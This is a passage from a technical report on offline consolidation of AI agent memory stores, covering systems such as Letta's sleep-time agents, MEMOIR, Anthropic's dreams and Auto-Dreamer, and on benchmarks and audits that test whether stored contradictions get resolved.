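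A system can wait to check whether a memory still holds until it is about to use it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes agents that record what each memory depends on and consult that record before using the memory. This was nearly as safe as checking every memory and took 37% fewer checks in the main test, provided the agent had recorded the right dependencies. Checking at the time of use also helps when a user asks a question after the system has corrected an address but before a background repair has rewritten a summary based on the old one.

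## Consolidating the store offline

An offline pass runs while nobody is waiting for an answer, so it has time to compare many entries at once and reread the conversations they came from. A write in the middle of a conversation rarely does either.

Comparing many entries no longer takes much computing. A store of 291 entries, at about 20 tokens each, fits in a prompt of roughly 6,000 tokens. "Broke a leg yesterday" and "cycles to work every day" appear in the same prompt even if their embeddings are very different. The model still has to detect the conflict, but it doesn't need a search to retrieve both entries.

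Rereading the conversations can reveal errors even when the entries look consistent. For example, if the system left "I misspoke" out of its entry about the penicillin allergy, the June transcript still contains those words. A transcript can also expose a false entry that no other entry contradicts, such as a deadline that the assistant suggested and the user never confirmed.

The best-known research on using idle time tested neither of these. Later systems do one or both.

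### Sleep-time compute

Researchers at Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term "sleep-time compute" in April 2025. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, start from the usual arrangement, in which a model receives a context c, such as a codebase, together with a question q. It then reasons its way to an answer a within a budget B:

T_B(q, c) → a

The user has to wait for this, and if they ask another question about the same codebase, the model repeats much of the work. With sleep-time compute, the model reads c before there is a question, guesses what somebody might ask, and writes a new version that includes useful conclusions:

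S(c) → c′

When a question arrives, the model answers it from c′ instead of c, with a much smaller budget b:

T_b(q, c′) → a

To test this, Lin and colleagues split existing maths problems into a context and a question. They used 7,500 school-level word problems and 60 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. With preparation, models needed about a fifth as much computation at question time to reach the same accuracy. Using more computation for preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on AIME.

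Preparation also cost less per question when several questions shared a context. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that tokens generated while a user waits cost ten times as much as tokens generated earlier. The gains were largest when the question was easy to predict from the context. On word problems where the model already had plenty of time to reason, preparation made its answers slightly worse, perhaps because c′ contained conclusions irrelevant to the question.

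These experiments measured how well a model can prepare for later questions. They didn't test whether it can settle contradictions, because nothing in a maths problem's context becomes false. The paper's final experiment, on software engineering, also aimed to reduce the computation needed once a question is asked.

Preparation can create more entries to reconcile. Because c′ is derived from c, it becomes outdated when c changes. If an assistant works out cycling routes from the user's flat in Tokyo overnight, the move to Osaka invalidates the routes as well as the address.

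### Letta's sleep-time agents

Letta released a product based on the same idea that month. According to Letta's *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), the software creates two agents. The main agent talks to the user and can search old messages and the archive, but it has no tools for editing its own memory blocks. A background agent, called the sleep-time agent, edits them.

Letta gives several reasons for the split. The main agent can reply faster if it doesn't stop to manage its memory, and it may be more reliable with fewer tools. The background agent can also tidy up notes that many small edits have made messy. Since nobody is waiting for it, developers can give it a slower, stronger model. In Letta's 2025 example, GPT-4o-mini handles the conversation, and GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs in the background.

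By default, the sleep-time agent receives the new messages and runs after every five steps the main agent takes. Letta's *Sleep-time agents* recommends running it about every five or ten steps, because more frequent runs use many more tokens for diminishing returns. The feature is still experimental.

This schedule makes the sleep-time agent more like a delayed writer than a reviewer. When the user retracts the penicillin allergy, the agent sees the new message and the block that contains the allergy, so it can correct the block. But it doesn't automatically receive the January conversation, so it won't discover that an old note misquoted the user unless a new message raises the matter. The documented tools also work only on blocks, so "a Tokyo cycling commuter" would stay in the archive.

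Waiting a fixed number of steps can also delay a correction. If the user mentions the move to Osaka two steps before the end of a conversation, the count might not reach five until they come back. The main agent can't correct the block in the meantime, though it may still see the user's message.

Letta expected sleep-time agents to help conversational assistants by reflecting on memories between conversations, but the results it cited came from maths problems. The forum complaint that background memory agents are often "kind of lazy" suggests they may not always make the edits they should. A developer could check by planting a few contradictions and seeing which remain after the agent runs.

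### Passes that compare entries with each other

LightMem, which did best of the four existing frameworks on STALE, appends new entries during the conversation and deals with conflicts later, in an offline pass. For each older entry, the pass collects similar entries with later dates. A model compares the old entry with them and chooses to update it, delete it or leave it unchanged. Only a newer entry can change an older one, so the model resolves any conflict it recognizes in favor of the newer entry.

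This arrangement is fast because the software can process many old entries in parallel. But LightMem doesn't use the extra time to search more widely. It still pairs entries by similarity, which works poorly for the broken leg, and it would still treat an old CV uploaded in July as newer than the move. LightMem also recognizes conflicts poorly, as its low update rate on STALE showed.

Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, were more worried about what consolidation destroys. Their system finds groups of similar entries and has a model write a shorter replacement for each group. The replacement z for a group C has to pass three checks:

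1. **Nothing important is missing.** A model judges z under three differently worded prompts. One asks whether it preserves the facts, another whether it could still answer future questions, and another looks for omissions and contradictions. At least 60% of the verdicts must be "lossless", which means two out of three.
2. **It covers the originals.** A separate score for how much of the source content a search can still retrieve must be at least 0.45.
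3. **It saves space.** z can be at most 90% as long as the original entries combined.

If the group contains an entry that has been especially useful for earlier answers, all three verdicts must be "lossless". The system keeps the original entries in an archive, so it can reverse a merge.

Anand and colleagues tested this on ten LoCoMo conversations. They audited 100 merges made with the checks and 100 without, and tried 1,120 questions that were answerable from the stores before merging.

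| | With the checks | Without the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the active store | 1.42% | 1.55% |
| Audited merges that lost a fact | 0 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Questions the store could no longer answer | 3 of 1,120 | 24 of 1,120 |

The checks prevented most of the damage while barely reducing compression. After finding no losses in 100 merges, the researchers put the upper limit on the true loss rate at 2.95% with 95% confidence. A more aggressive policy, which also removed entries that seemed unnecessary, shrank the stores by 7.15% but destroyed needed information in 385 of 615 audited operations.

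A lossless merge can still preserve a falsehood. If the store contains the false penicillin allergy three times, a faithful merge leaves one entry, which is easier to correct later but still false. Merging can also hide an entry's age, because the new entry takes the latest date in the group. For example, if the system merged "lives in Tokyo" from January with a May note about the Tokyo flat, the old address would be dated May.

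MEMOIR has a separate operation for contradictions. It selects a pair of entries if their cosine similarity is at least 0.85 and a word-based detector finds signs of negation or conflict. A model then judges the pair using three prompts, and if most verdicts favor replacement, the system retires the older entry and keeps a link to it.

These requirements are strict. "Lives in Tokyo" and "moved to Osaka" contain no negation, so the detector might not flag them, and the broken leg would almost certainly fail the similarity test. Anand and colleagues report that this operation prevented 82.9% of stale retrievals, but they also say a large-scale evaluation is still to come, and the number is hard to rely on until they complete it. The audit of the 100 merges tested only whether consolidation preserves information.

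### Claude's dreams

Anthropic introduced a pass that rereads old conversations in May 2026. It calls this "dreaming", after the way the human brain replays recent experiences during sleep and turns some of them into lasting knowledge. The feature is a research preview for Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, and Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how a run works:

1. A developer chooses one existing memory store, between 1 and 100 past sessions, and a Claude model. They can add general instructions, such as to focus on coding preferences.
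2. The service makes a copy of the store.
3. Claude reads the store and the session transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns that it finds across sessions.
4. The developer receives a new store and can attach it to future sessions or discard it. The original store stays as it was.

Mem0's similarly named Dream changes the labels on entries in the existing store, whereas a Claude dream produces a complete alternative.

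Using the latest value gives the right current answer for both the move and the allergy, since Osaka replaces Tokyo and the retraction replaces the allergy. But the documentation includes no guarantee that old values are kept as history, so the new store may lack the Tokyo address. A developer who wants to keep past addresses could ask for them in the instructions, which can set conventions for the whole store.

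Anthropic warns that instructing a dream to change one sentence generally has no effect, because the process builds a new store from the material it reads. A developer who already knows that the penicillin entry is false would do better to edit it directly.

The result also depends on which sessions the dream receives. If it receives the January conversation, in which the user claims to be allergic to penicillin, but not the June one, the transcript will appear to confirm the false entry. A developer with more than 100 sessions has to run several dreams or leave some sessions out.

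A dream usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours. Entries that agents write to the original store during that time probably won't be in the output, because the dream started from a copy. A developer should pause writing or add the missing entries before switching to the new store. Anthropic also lets developers attach both stores, but an agent that searches both could find Osaka in one and Tokyo in the other.

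### A false note about a mountain

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) gives an example of a dream correcting a false entry. Claude played *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player travels between towns, and kept notes in a folder. The trouble began at Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east.

According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their team, as a landmark. The Center stood before the cave, but Claude wrote down that it was on the eastern side. So when Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and marked Mt. Moon as finished.

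A few steps later, Claude dropped down a one-way ledge onto the road it had come from. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop. Claude decided it had walked too far west, so evidence that should have exposed the mistake reinforced it instead.

The researchers then ran a dream on the folder. Claude compared the notes with the session log, found the error and rewrote the notes. With the corrected notes, it went straight back to Mt. Moon, got through the cave and reached Cerulean City, the next town. With the false notes, it returned to the earlier road three times, retreated to the town before the mountain and never reached Cerulean City.

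Comparing entries with each other might well have failed here. The note that Mt. Moon was finished was newer than the note about the building and agreed with it, so favoring the newest entry would have corrected nothing. The log contained independent evidence.

This is one error in one game, so it doesn't show how often dreams find false entries or damage true ones. A game log is also an unusually good source because it records what the game displayed. A conversation transcript records only what people said. The system can use it to catch an entry that misquotes the user, but it needs a later correction or other evidence to catch the user's own mistake.

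### Anthropic's other memory experiments

An offline pass has less to repair when the model takes better notes. In the Pokémon experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files after about 10,000 steps, including one for every battle and every item it picked up. Much of this soon went out of date as the game state changed. Claude Fable 5 mainly recorded plans and strategies it had tested, and left out information the game displayed every turn, such as the player's position.

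InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) reports that the two folders hold about 978,000 and 43,400 characters. Fable 5 had earned four of the badges that mark progress in the game, and Sonnet 3.7 had earned one. Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so its notes can't explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that an agent can easily avoid stale entries by not storing facts it can look up whenever it needs them.

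Anthropic also tested whether agents learned from their mistakes while answering questions about a database. After each answer, Claude learned the correct one and could write a note for next time. Sonnet 4.6 left files full of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 began to mark which facts it had checked, and most of Opus 5's notes contained a rule and how Claude knew it was right. Such notes would be much easier to judge in an offline pass, which could give a tested rule more weight than a guess.

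In another experiment, Claude used repeated dreams to build a wiki from about 350,000 internal files of Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Over 128 sessions, it added pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the files. The researchers then asked 25 questions and scored the answers against a list of criteria.

| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
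| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and the finished wiki | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki by itself did slightly worse than a search of the original files. It worked best as a guide to those files. On 24 questions about company mergers, many of which required information from several documents, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. A wiki didn't clearly help on a task where most questions could each be answered from a single document. In one case, the wiki took up 203 kilobytes, compared with 115 for the original documents.

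Agents working offline can lose each other's updates, just as agents in a live conversation can. In one legal task, several agents wrote to a shared table of contract terms at the same time, overwrote each other's work and left terms out. A brief based on the wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude then revised the instructions so that one agent wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms exactly, which improved the result.

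As *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) points out, these experiments used different models, data and scoring methods, so their results can't be combined into one ranking of memory designs. The experiments also offer little evidence about contradictions, apart from the note about Mt. Moon. A wiki can meet more of the criteria because it is easier to search, even if it contains no fewer false claims.

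### Auto-Dreamer replaces whole regions

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, trained a model specifically for offline consolidation. While an agent works, a separate model adds entries after each session and never changes old ones. Every few sessions, the consolidator takes part of the store, called a region, and replaces it. If B is the store, R the region and S the new set of entries, the result is

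B* = (B \ R) ∪ S

The region consists of entries written since the last pass and older entries the agent retrieved during the same period. The consolidator can search these entries and open the session records they came from. It then writes new entries from scratch. An existing entry's content survives only if the consolidator includes it in the new entries, whereas LightMem keeps an entry unless the model changes it.

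Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator by rewarding it when an agent using the new entries did well on tasks. They also removed some of the entries at random and measured the effect:

reward = U(S) + α(U(S) − average U(S with entries removed))

U is the agent's performance, and α sets the weight of the second part. Entries were useful if performance falls without them, probably redundant if it stays the same, and harmful if it improves. An outdated entry can therefore lower the reward only if a training task depends on it.

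The researchers trained the consolidator on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, and also tested it on household tasks in ALFWorld and web tasks in WebArena. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and, in brackets, the final size of the store in tokens.

| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| Mem0 | 26.8 (89,854) | 30.6 (119,013) | 50.3 (43,355) |
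| LightMem | 28.1 (272,074) | 31.2 (130,001) | 52.0 (370,874) |
| Auto-Dreamer before training | 31.4 (5,700) | 59.2 (6,900) | 46.6 (1,067) |
| Auto-Dreamer | 41.1 (6,947) | 60.2 (10,954) | 52.3 (927) |

Auto-Dreamer had the highest success rate on all three, though its lead on WebArena was tiny. LightMem's offline pass didn't keep its store small. That may be partly because LightMem was designed for conversations, while these stores mostly contained lessons about completing tasks.

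Replacing a region accounts for most of the reduction in size, since the untrained version's stores were already 6 to 11 times smaller than without consolidation. Training had its biggest effect on ScienceWorld. In a separate test, every method started from the same fixed store, and those with a consolidation step ran it once. Auto-Dreamer again came first, leading the next best method by 2.3 points on ScienceWorld and 2.6 on ALFWorld, compared with 7.0 and 1.8 in the main test. The main ablations didn't include a version without access to the session records, so it isn't clear how much rereading them helped.

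In an example from Ye and colleagues, one task asks the agent to find the animal with the longest lifespan. After several such tasks, the store contained one entry with crocodile as the answer and another with sea turtle. The consolidator replaced both with a rule to compare the lifespans of the animals available. The agent got stuck and failed with the old entries but succeeded in three steps with the new rule.

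This is a good solution for that task because the answers contradicted each other only when the original entries left out the context: each was right for a different group of animals. The same approach would be useless for a home address. If the consolidator replaced Tokyo and Osaka with "check which city the user currently lives in", it would remove the contradiction but lose the answer.

The consolidator sometimes removed facts that the agent needed. In one household task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a lamp. The untrained consolidator kept details of where such objects were, while the trained one left only general advice on examining objects and using lights. With only that advice, the agent kept searching the wrong desk and failed. Personal memories consist largely of specific facts like these, so a consolidator trained to write general lessons could be a poor fit for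 an assistant.

### Cost, delay and the damage from a bad pass

| System | When the pass runs | Time and cost | What a bad pass can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letta's sleep-time agents | Every 5 steps by default | More frequent runs use more tokens | The blocks in the main agent's prompt |
| MEMOIR | Every 8 queries in the tests | Typically 2.85 seconds and $0.0003 | One group of entries, with the originals archived |
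| Auto-Dreamer | Every 8 or 10 sessions on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld | A limited number of steps per pass | A whole region, with the session records kept |
| Claude's dreams | On a schedule or when a developer starts one | Minutes to a few hours; cost grows with the number and length of sessions | Nothing, until an agent uses the new store |

Rereading conversations accounts for much of the difference in token use. MEMOIR's pass reads about 1,400 tokens, whereas a dream that read 100 sessions of 20,000 tokens each would process two million. That may be worthwhile once a week for an agent that many people depend on, but it is a lot of processing to check a detail such as whether one user still cycles to work. The system could use fewer tokens by comparing the entries first and rereading only the conversations behind those that conflict or could cause harm. This would still miss false entries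 that don't conflict with any others, so the system should also check a random sample.

On ScienceWorld, Auto-Dreamer did better when it consolidated after every ten sessions than after every session or every 20. A single session probably gave it too little to compare, while with 20 it had to work through more material at once.

The delay matters more for some facts than for others. Correcting an outdated restaurant preference can wait for the next offline pass. But if a user who had denied having a penicillin allergy later reports one, the assistant needs to update its memory before it next gives medical advice. A system should correct facts like this at write time and use the offline pass to catch any it missed.

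A mistake at write time usually affects one or two entries, but an offline pass can rewrite the whole store. If a nightly pass wrongly changes 1% of the entries it reads, a store of 291 entries gains about three errors a night, or nearly 90 in a month if the errors fall on different entries and nothing repairs them. Repeated rewriting can compound the damage, as it did to GPT-5.4's lessons from puzzles. The pass should therefore go back to the original records before changing an entry, and leave all other entries unchanged.

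A separate output store limits the risk only if somebody checks it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a choice between reviewing changes and letting dreams update memory automatically. Few people will reread the entire store after every dream, but they could review a list of changed entries. Entries that load at the start of every session deserve the most attention because a false one can affect every answer.

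### How offline passes answer the five questions

| Question | Letta's sleep-time agents | LightMem and MEMOIR | Claude's dreams | Auto-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it find the old entry? | Yes, if it is in a block | Only if the two entries are similar enough | Probably, since Claude works through the store, but there is no measured rate | Only if the entry is new or the agent used it recently |
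| Does it judge the kind of conflict? | Only if the agent describes the difference | No, the newer entry replaces the older one | It can, if the transcripts include the user's explanation | Not reliably; it may drop both entries |
| Does it produce one current value? | In blocks, if the agent makes the edit | Yes, if it recognizes the conflict | Yes, if it recognizes the conflict | Sometimes it writes a general rule instead |
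| Does it revise derived entries? | Only those in blocks | Only if it treats a summary as a conflicting entry | It can, because it rebuilds the store | Only those in the region |
| Can someone undo the change? | Old messages help | MEMOIR archives the originals | Yes, the old store is intact | The session records help |

Claude's dreams have the best chance of reconciling all three conflicts in the small store. Given the January and June sessions, Claude could add a date to the move, remove the false allergy and mark the cycling habit as suspended. It could then rewrite the summary, "a Tokyo cycling commuter", even without a link to its sources, because the summary is part of the store Claude is rebuilding.

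Undoing one mistake is harder than undoing the whole dream. If a dream corrects 40 entries and wrongly deletes the user's old address, going back to the previous store restores the address but also the 40 errors. The developer would do better to keep the new store and copy the missing address back from the old one.

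## Checking whether a contradiction was resolved

Suppose a user has moved from Tokyo to Osaka, and the assistant answers "Osaka" when they ask where they live. The memory store may have one current address, or it may still list both cities and leave the model to work out which is newer. The answer is the same either way, so someone has to read the store to tell whether the contradiction was resolved there.

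### Why correct answers are weak evidence

A capable model can answer correctly from a memory store full of contradictions. In Murshed's test, Qwen2.5-14B did so almost every time once each statement had a year beside it.

A model can also answer wrongly when the memory store contains the right information. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, had agents help simulated users who each had 31 hidden traits, experiences and preferences. They measured how well a model could reconstruct these from the agent's memory, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Mem0, the model scored 0.61 when it read the whole store but 0.47 when it saw only five search results, so the search missed some of the information in the store. *Conversational Hallucination Drift* reports wrong answers even when the correct answer was in the model's context.

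Success at tasks can be an even worse measure. Ma and colleagues' agents completed 99.9% of their tasks with no memory at all.

Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test in *Beyond Downstream QA*. They fed a memory system documents covering 30 facts that developed over time, inspected its store after each document, and asked questions at the end. The scores for the store and the answers differed by 16.8 points on average. For 21% of the facts, one score met a pass mark of 50% and the other did not. The store usually scored higher.

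Part of that gap arises because the store's score averages every stage of a fact's history, while the questions cover only the last stage. The store's score also counts how many of the expected claims are present, so a leftover Tokyo address wouldn't lower it. An audit has to check for entries that shouldn't be there as well as missing ones.

Even two systems that both give wrong answers may need different repairs. In *MemShift*, a user changes the definition of "important contacts", which makes some stored lists wrong. One memory never noticed the change, and 7.5% of its values for the affected items were right. Another noticed nearly every change but usually recalculated the list incorrectly, and 6.7% were right. The benchmark separates the two failures with this equation:

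accuracy = (1 − m)r + ma

Here m is the share of changes the memory missed, r is the share of its repairs that were right, and a is its accuracy on the items it missed. The first memory missed every change (m = 1), so its overall accuracy was a. The second missed very few (m close to 0), so better detection would hardly have helped it.

### HaluMem scores each step separately

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores extraction, updating and answering separately. It follows 20 simulated users whose jobs, health, relationships and tastes change over the years. The researchers wrote each user's events and the facts worth remembering before generating the conversations, so they had an answer key for every session.

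After each session, the software runs up to three checks:

- **Extraction:** GPT-4o compares the new entries with the facts that the system should have stored. The conversations also contain 2,648 distractors, which are false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms.
- **Updating:** for each of 3,122 updates, the software retrieves the ten most relevant entries. GPT-4o judges whether they contain the new version, an incorrect version or neither.
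- **Answering:** GPT-4o answers questions from 20 retrieved entries, and another GPT-4o prompt grades the answers. There are 3,467 questions in all.

HaluMem-Medium has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. HaluMem-Long adds unrelated talk to bring this to about a million. These are the results for Medium, in percent:

| System | Facts extracted | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates omitted | Answers correct |
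|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 62.1 | 0.4 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
| Zep | not measured | 47.3 | 0.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43.3 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 75.2 | 54.7 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 82.5 | 54.1 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 94.3 | 35.3 |

Systems rarely recorded a wrong update, but most missed more than half of the updates. MemOS did best, partly because it stored far more entries than Mem0 (71,793 versus 16,291). But it ignored only 44.9% of the distractors, compared with 56.8% for Mem0.

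Zep, Mem0 and Supermemory score within three points of each other on question answering, yet Zep made nearly three times as many correct updates as Supermemory. One reason is that only 180 of the questions are about facts that changed. Another 828 ask about things the user never mentioned, and the right response is to say so. An assistant with no stored memories could get all 828 right, and score 24%, by always saying it didn't know. On HaluMem-Long, Mem0 made only 1.5% of the updates correctly but still answered 28.1% of the questions correctly.

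### Where the missing updates went

Chen and colleagues attribute most omissions to failed extraction, since a system can't update a fact it never stored. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the share. If Mem0 extracted updated facts as often as other facts, it failed to extract about 57 in every 100. It omitted 74 updates in every 100, so failed extraction would explain about three-quarters of the omissions, and the other 17 would have been lost later. By the same calculation, failed extraction would explain about 26 of MemOS's 37 omissions.

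Poor extraction isn't the only cause of failed updates, though. *DeltaMem* (2026) reports that LightMem scored 70.8 on HaluMem's combined measure of extraction, well above Mem0's 57.3, but made only 7.4% of the updates correctly. LightMem leaves conflicts to an offline pass, while HaluMem checks the store straight after each session. Some of the missing updates may therefore only have been delayed, so it is worth checking the store again after consolidation.

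The update score also doesn't show whether a system reconciled its entries. The judge sees only the top ten search results, so it can't detect an old entry that ranks eleventh. If the new entry ranks eleventh, the judge records an omission even though the system stored the fact.

HaluMem's instructions require a correct update to replace the old version or mark it as outdated, but they have no specific category for a store that contains both versions as current. The judge would presumably label such a case "other". It almost never used that label, since the correct, wrong and omitted rates add up to nearly 100% for every system. It's unlikely that these systems left an old entry beside a new one so rarely, and the judge probably accepted some of these cases as correct.

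Some of the updates aren't contradictions either. In one example, a similar statement that specifies mental health replaces "considering a career change due to health impacts", which was vague but not false.

### Later results on HaluMem

Several 2026 papers tested newer systems on HaluMem. Besides *DeltaMem*, these papers include *TRUSTMEM*, *MemReader* and *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, which introduces a system called MOSAIC. The table gives their results on Medium, with the combined extraction score in the first column.

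| System | Extraction | Updates correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaMem, 8B trained version | 80.7 | 41.5 | 66.4 |
| TRUSTMEM | 69.5 | 46.8 | not given here |
| MOSAIC | 86.8 | 55.8 | 73.1 |
| MemReader, 4B | 98.2 | 94.6 | below MemOS |

MemReader, MemOS, DeltaMem and Zep would rank in a different order by answers than by updates. MemReader omitted only 5.1% of the updates, so a system can avoid most of the omissions seen in 2025, but MemOS answered more questions correctly. DeltaMem beat Zep on answers by 11 points but made fewer correct updates.

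Comparisons with the 2025 systems are less reliable because researchers often copied the old results instead of rerunning the systems. The copied results came from GPT-4o, while MOSAIC used a Qwen model from February 2026 and *MemGuard* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A newer model or a different judge could account for some of the improvement.

MOSAIC made 83.3% of the updates correctly on Long but only 55.8% on Medium, even though Long contains the same updates with unrelated conversation added. Until someone explains that difference, neither figure is good evidence of how well MOSAIC handles contradictions.

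*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compared designs more broadly and found that graph-based systems handled updates most reliably, while popular fact-extraction tools and append-only stores had trouble overwriting specific facts.

### An audit with 100 planted conflicts

A developer can check a memory system more directly by planting conflicts and exporting the entire store. Some products make exporting difficult. Zep's API couldn't retrieve everything stored from one session, so Chen and colleagues couldn't measure Zep's extraction.

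1. **Write the answer key.** Create 40 changes, such as a move; 20 corrections, such as a mistaken allergy; and 40 propagated conflicts, such as a broken leg that stops someone from cycling. For each, write down what should be current afterwards, what should remain as history and what was never true. Add 100 facts that stay true, including some that resemble the outdated ones, such as a sister who lives in Tokyo.
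2. **Turn the key into conversations.** Spread the statements over dozens of sessions with unrelated talk between them. Users should state some changes outright and only hint at others.
3. **Export the store before the conflicts arrive.** This shows whether the old facts got in and which summaries the system built on them.
4. **Introduce the conflicts and export it again.** Keep the logs, which show which old entries the system retrieved.
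5. **Run consolidation and export it a third time.** For a system without a consolidation pass, skip this step.
6. **Ask three questions about each conflict.** STALE's three types work well: a direct question ("Where do I live?"), one that presupposes the old fact ("Which Tokyo gym is nearest to my flat?") and an indirect one ("Can you find me a dentist?"). Use a copy of the store, so that the questions don't add entries to the original.
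7. **Run the controls.** Ask the same questions with no memory. Also run the conversations without the conflicts, as *MemShift* does with its parallel histories, to see which entries would have changed anyway.

HaluMem asks each question only in the session that first makes it answerable, so *Route to Remember* (2026) repeats the questions 20 to 80 sessions later. An audit should also repeat its questions in later sessions, because outdated information can resurface. For example, a system may return a user's old address after the conversation about their move has dropped out of the prompt.

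The score should depend on the final memory store, whatever edits produced it. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) gives equal credit to different edits that produce equivalent stores. For example, a system could rewrite "lives in Tokyo" as "lived in Tokyo until May", or keep the old text and add an end date.

Outdated summaries are the hardest to count. A search for "Tokyo" finds "a Tokyo cycling commuter" but misses "enjoys riding along the Sumida", which refers to a river in Tokyo. Links from summaries to their sources would help, but *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a system must record these links when it writes the entries. Otherwise, an auditor can inspect only the current values and has to read the summaries one by one.

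### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a developer audits two systems, A and B. The numbers are invented. Both stored all the old facts and all the new statements, and each had written summaries based on 60 of the old facts.

| Count | A, after writing | A, after consolidation | B, after writing | B, after consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old entries found | 65 | 70 | 75 | 90 |
| Old entries handled correctly | 5 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
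| Old entries wrongly deleted | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Old entries left stale | 95 | 90 | 38 | 15 |
| Summaries still using the old fact, out of 60 | 60 | 57 | 50 | 12 |
| Unchanged facts that survived, out of 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 |

An old entry counts as found if the system retrieved it while dealing with the conflict. The system handles the entry correctly if it dates it when the fact has changed, retracts it when the fact was wrong, or suspends it when it describes a habit that may no longer apply. An entry counts as wrongly deleted if it should have been kept as history. The correctly handled, wrongly deleted and stale entries add up to 100 in each column.

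Now the developer asks 100 questions of each type:

| Correct answers | A | B | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 95 | 85 | 0 |
| Presupposing | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Indirect | 65 | 75 | 40 |
| Total, out of 300 | 240 | 240 | 50 |

Both systems score 80%, but System A left 90 old entries looking current and System B left 15. A does well because its search returns 50 dated entries to a strong model, which usually picks the newer one. B's search returns only three entries, so it often misses a correct entry.

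To check this explanation, the developer could give the same model each full store, as Ma and colleagues did. If B rises to 280 correct answers and A only to 245, then B needs a better search, and A needs to resolve more conflicts when it writes or consolidates memories. A found 70 of the old entries but handled only 10 correctly, so its main problem is judging them. A's score could fall sharply if the developer switched it to a cheaper model or a shorter list of results.

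Twelve summaries still used old facts, so even B didn't fully resolve 80 conflicts. If all 12 belonged to conflicts that B had otherwise handled correctly, it fully resolved only 68.

Checking the unchanged facts shows losses that the other counts miss. B lost four out of 100, and at that rate a store of 291 entries would lose about 12. Without this control, a system could appear to do well by deleting almost everything, since few stale entries would remain. One real system, tested by Toma and colleagues, altered its facts 22.2% of the time when a new document only confirmed them.

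The no-memory control matters most for the indirect questions. General advice was enough to answer 40 of them correctly without memory, so A's memory added 25 correct answers and B's added 35.

One hundred conflicts are enough to distinguish these two stores, but too few to compare stores with similar scores. The margin of error on B's 80% is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. With only 20 corrections, the margin on the same percentage would be about 18 points, so a developer who cares most about medical corrections should plant many more of them.

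### What each kind of test can hide

Language models grade most of these tests, and they make mistakes. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *MemOps* that DeepSeek V4 Flash did slightly better when they scattered the evidence through a long history than when they put it right before the question, which they attribute partly to unstable grading. *MemShift* avoids this problem by using software to compare dates, names and lists with the answer key. That works for facts such as a home city, but a person or a model still has to judge whether "used to ride in most days" presents cycling as a current habit.

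The answer key can be wrong too. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in 6.4% of LoCoMo's key, and people who checked a sample of HaluMem rated 95.7% of the items correct. Errors in the key hardly matter for a system that makes only a quarter of the updates it should, but MemReader's 94.6% is so close to 95.7% that they could affect its ranking.

Generated conversations also tend to state changes more explicitly than real ones. In one HaluMem example, the user says, "Actually, my health has worsened to 'Poor'". Few people talk like that, and a system that catches such statements may still miss a change implied by a passing remark about a leg cast. An audit should report stated and implied conflicts separately. Developers can also replay real conversations, with the users' permission, but then someone has to write the answer key by hand.

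Short tests can make a system look much better than it is. Mem0 extracted 42.9% of the facts in HaluMem-Medium but 3.2% in HaluMem-Long, which differs only in having more unrelated conversation. However, a long test may measure only the effect of length. If a system never stores the old fact, the audit can't show how it would have handled the contradiction. The export before the conflicts is important because it shows whether the old fact was stored.

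Finally, companies often test their own products. Staff at MemTensor, which makes MemOS, helped write both *HaluMem* and *MemOps*. MemOS made the most correct updates in *HaluMem* and beat Mem0 by 78.5% to 54.3% on answers in *MemOps*. An earlier summary of *HaluMem* covered only four competing products, all of which made fewer than half of the updates correctly, and said results for other systems such as MemOS would follow. MemTensor therefore knew the test and its rivals' scores before it published MemOS's scores.

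That doesn't make the results wrong, and MemTensor released the code and data for others to check. In *MemOps*, a plain search over whole conversation sessions also beat MemOS, scoring 84.5%. But a developer choosing between products should run them on the same conversations, with the same model and the same number of search results, and hide some of the planted conflicts from the vendors.
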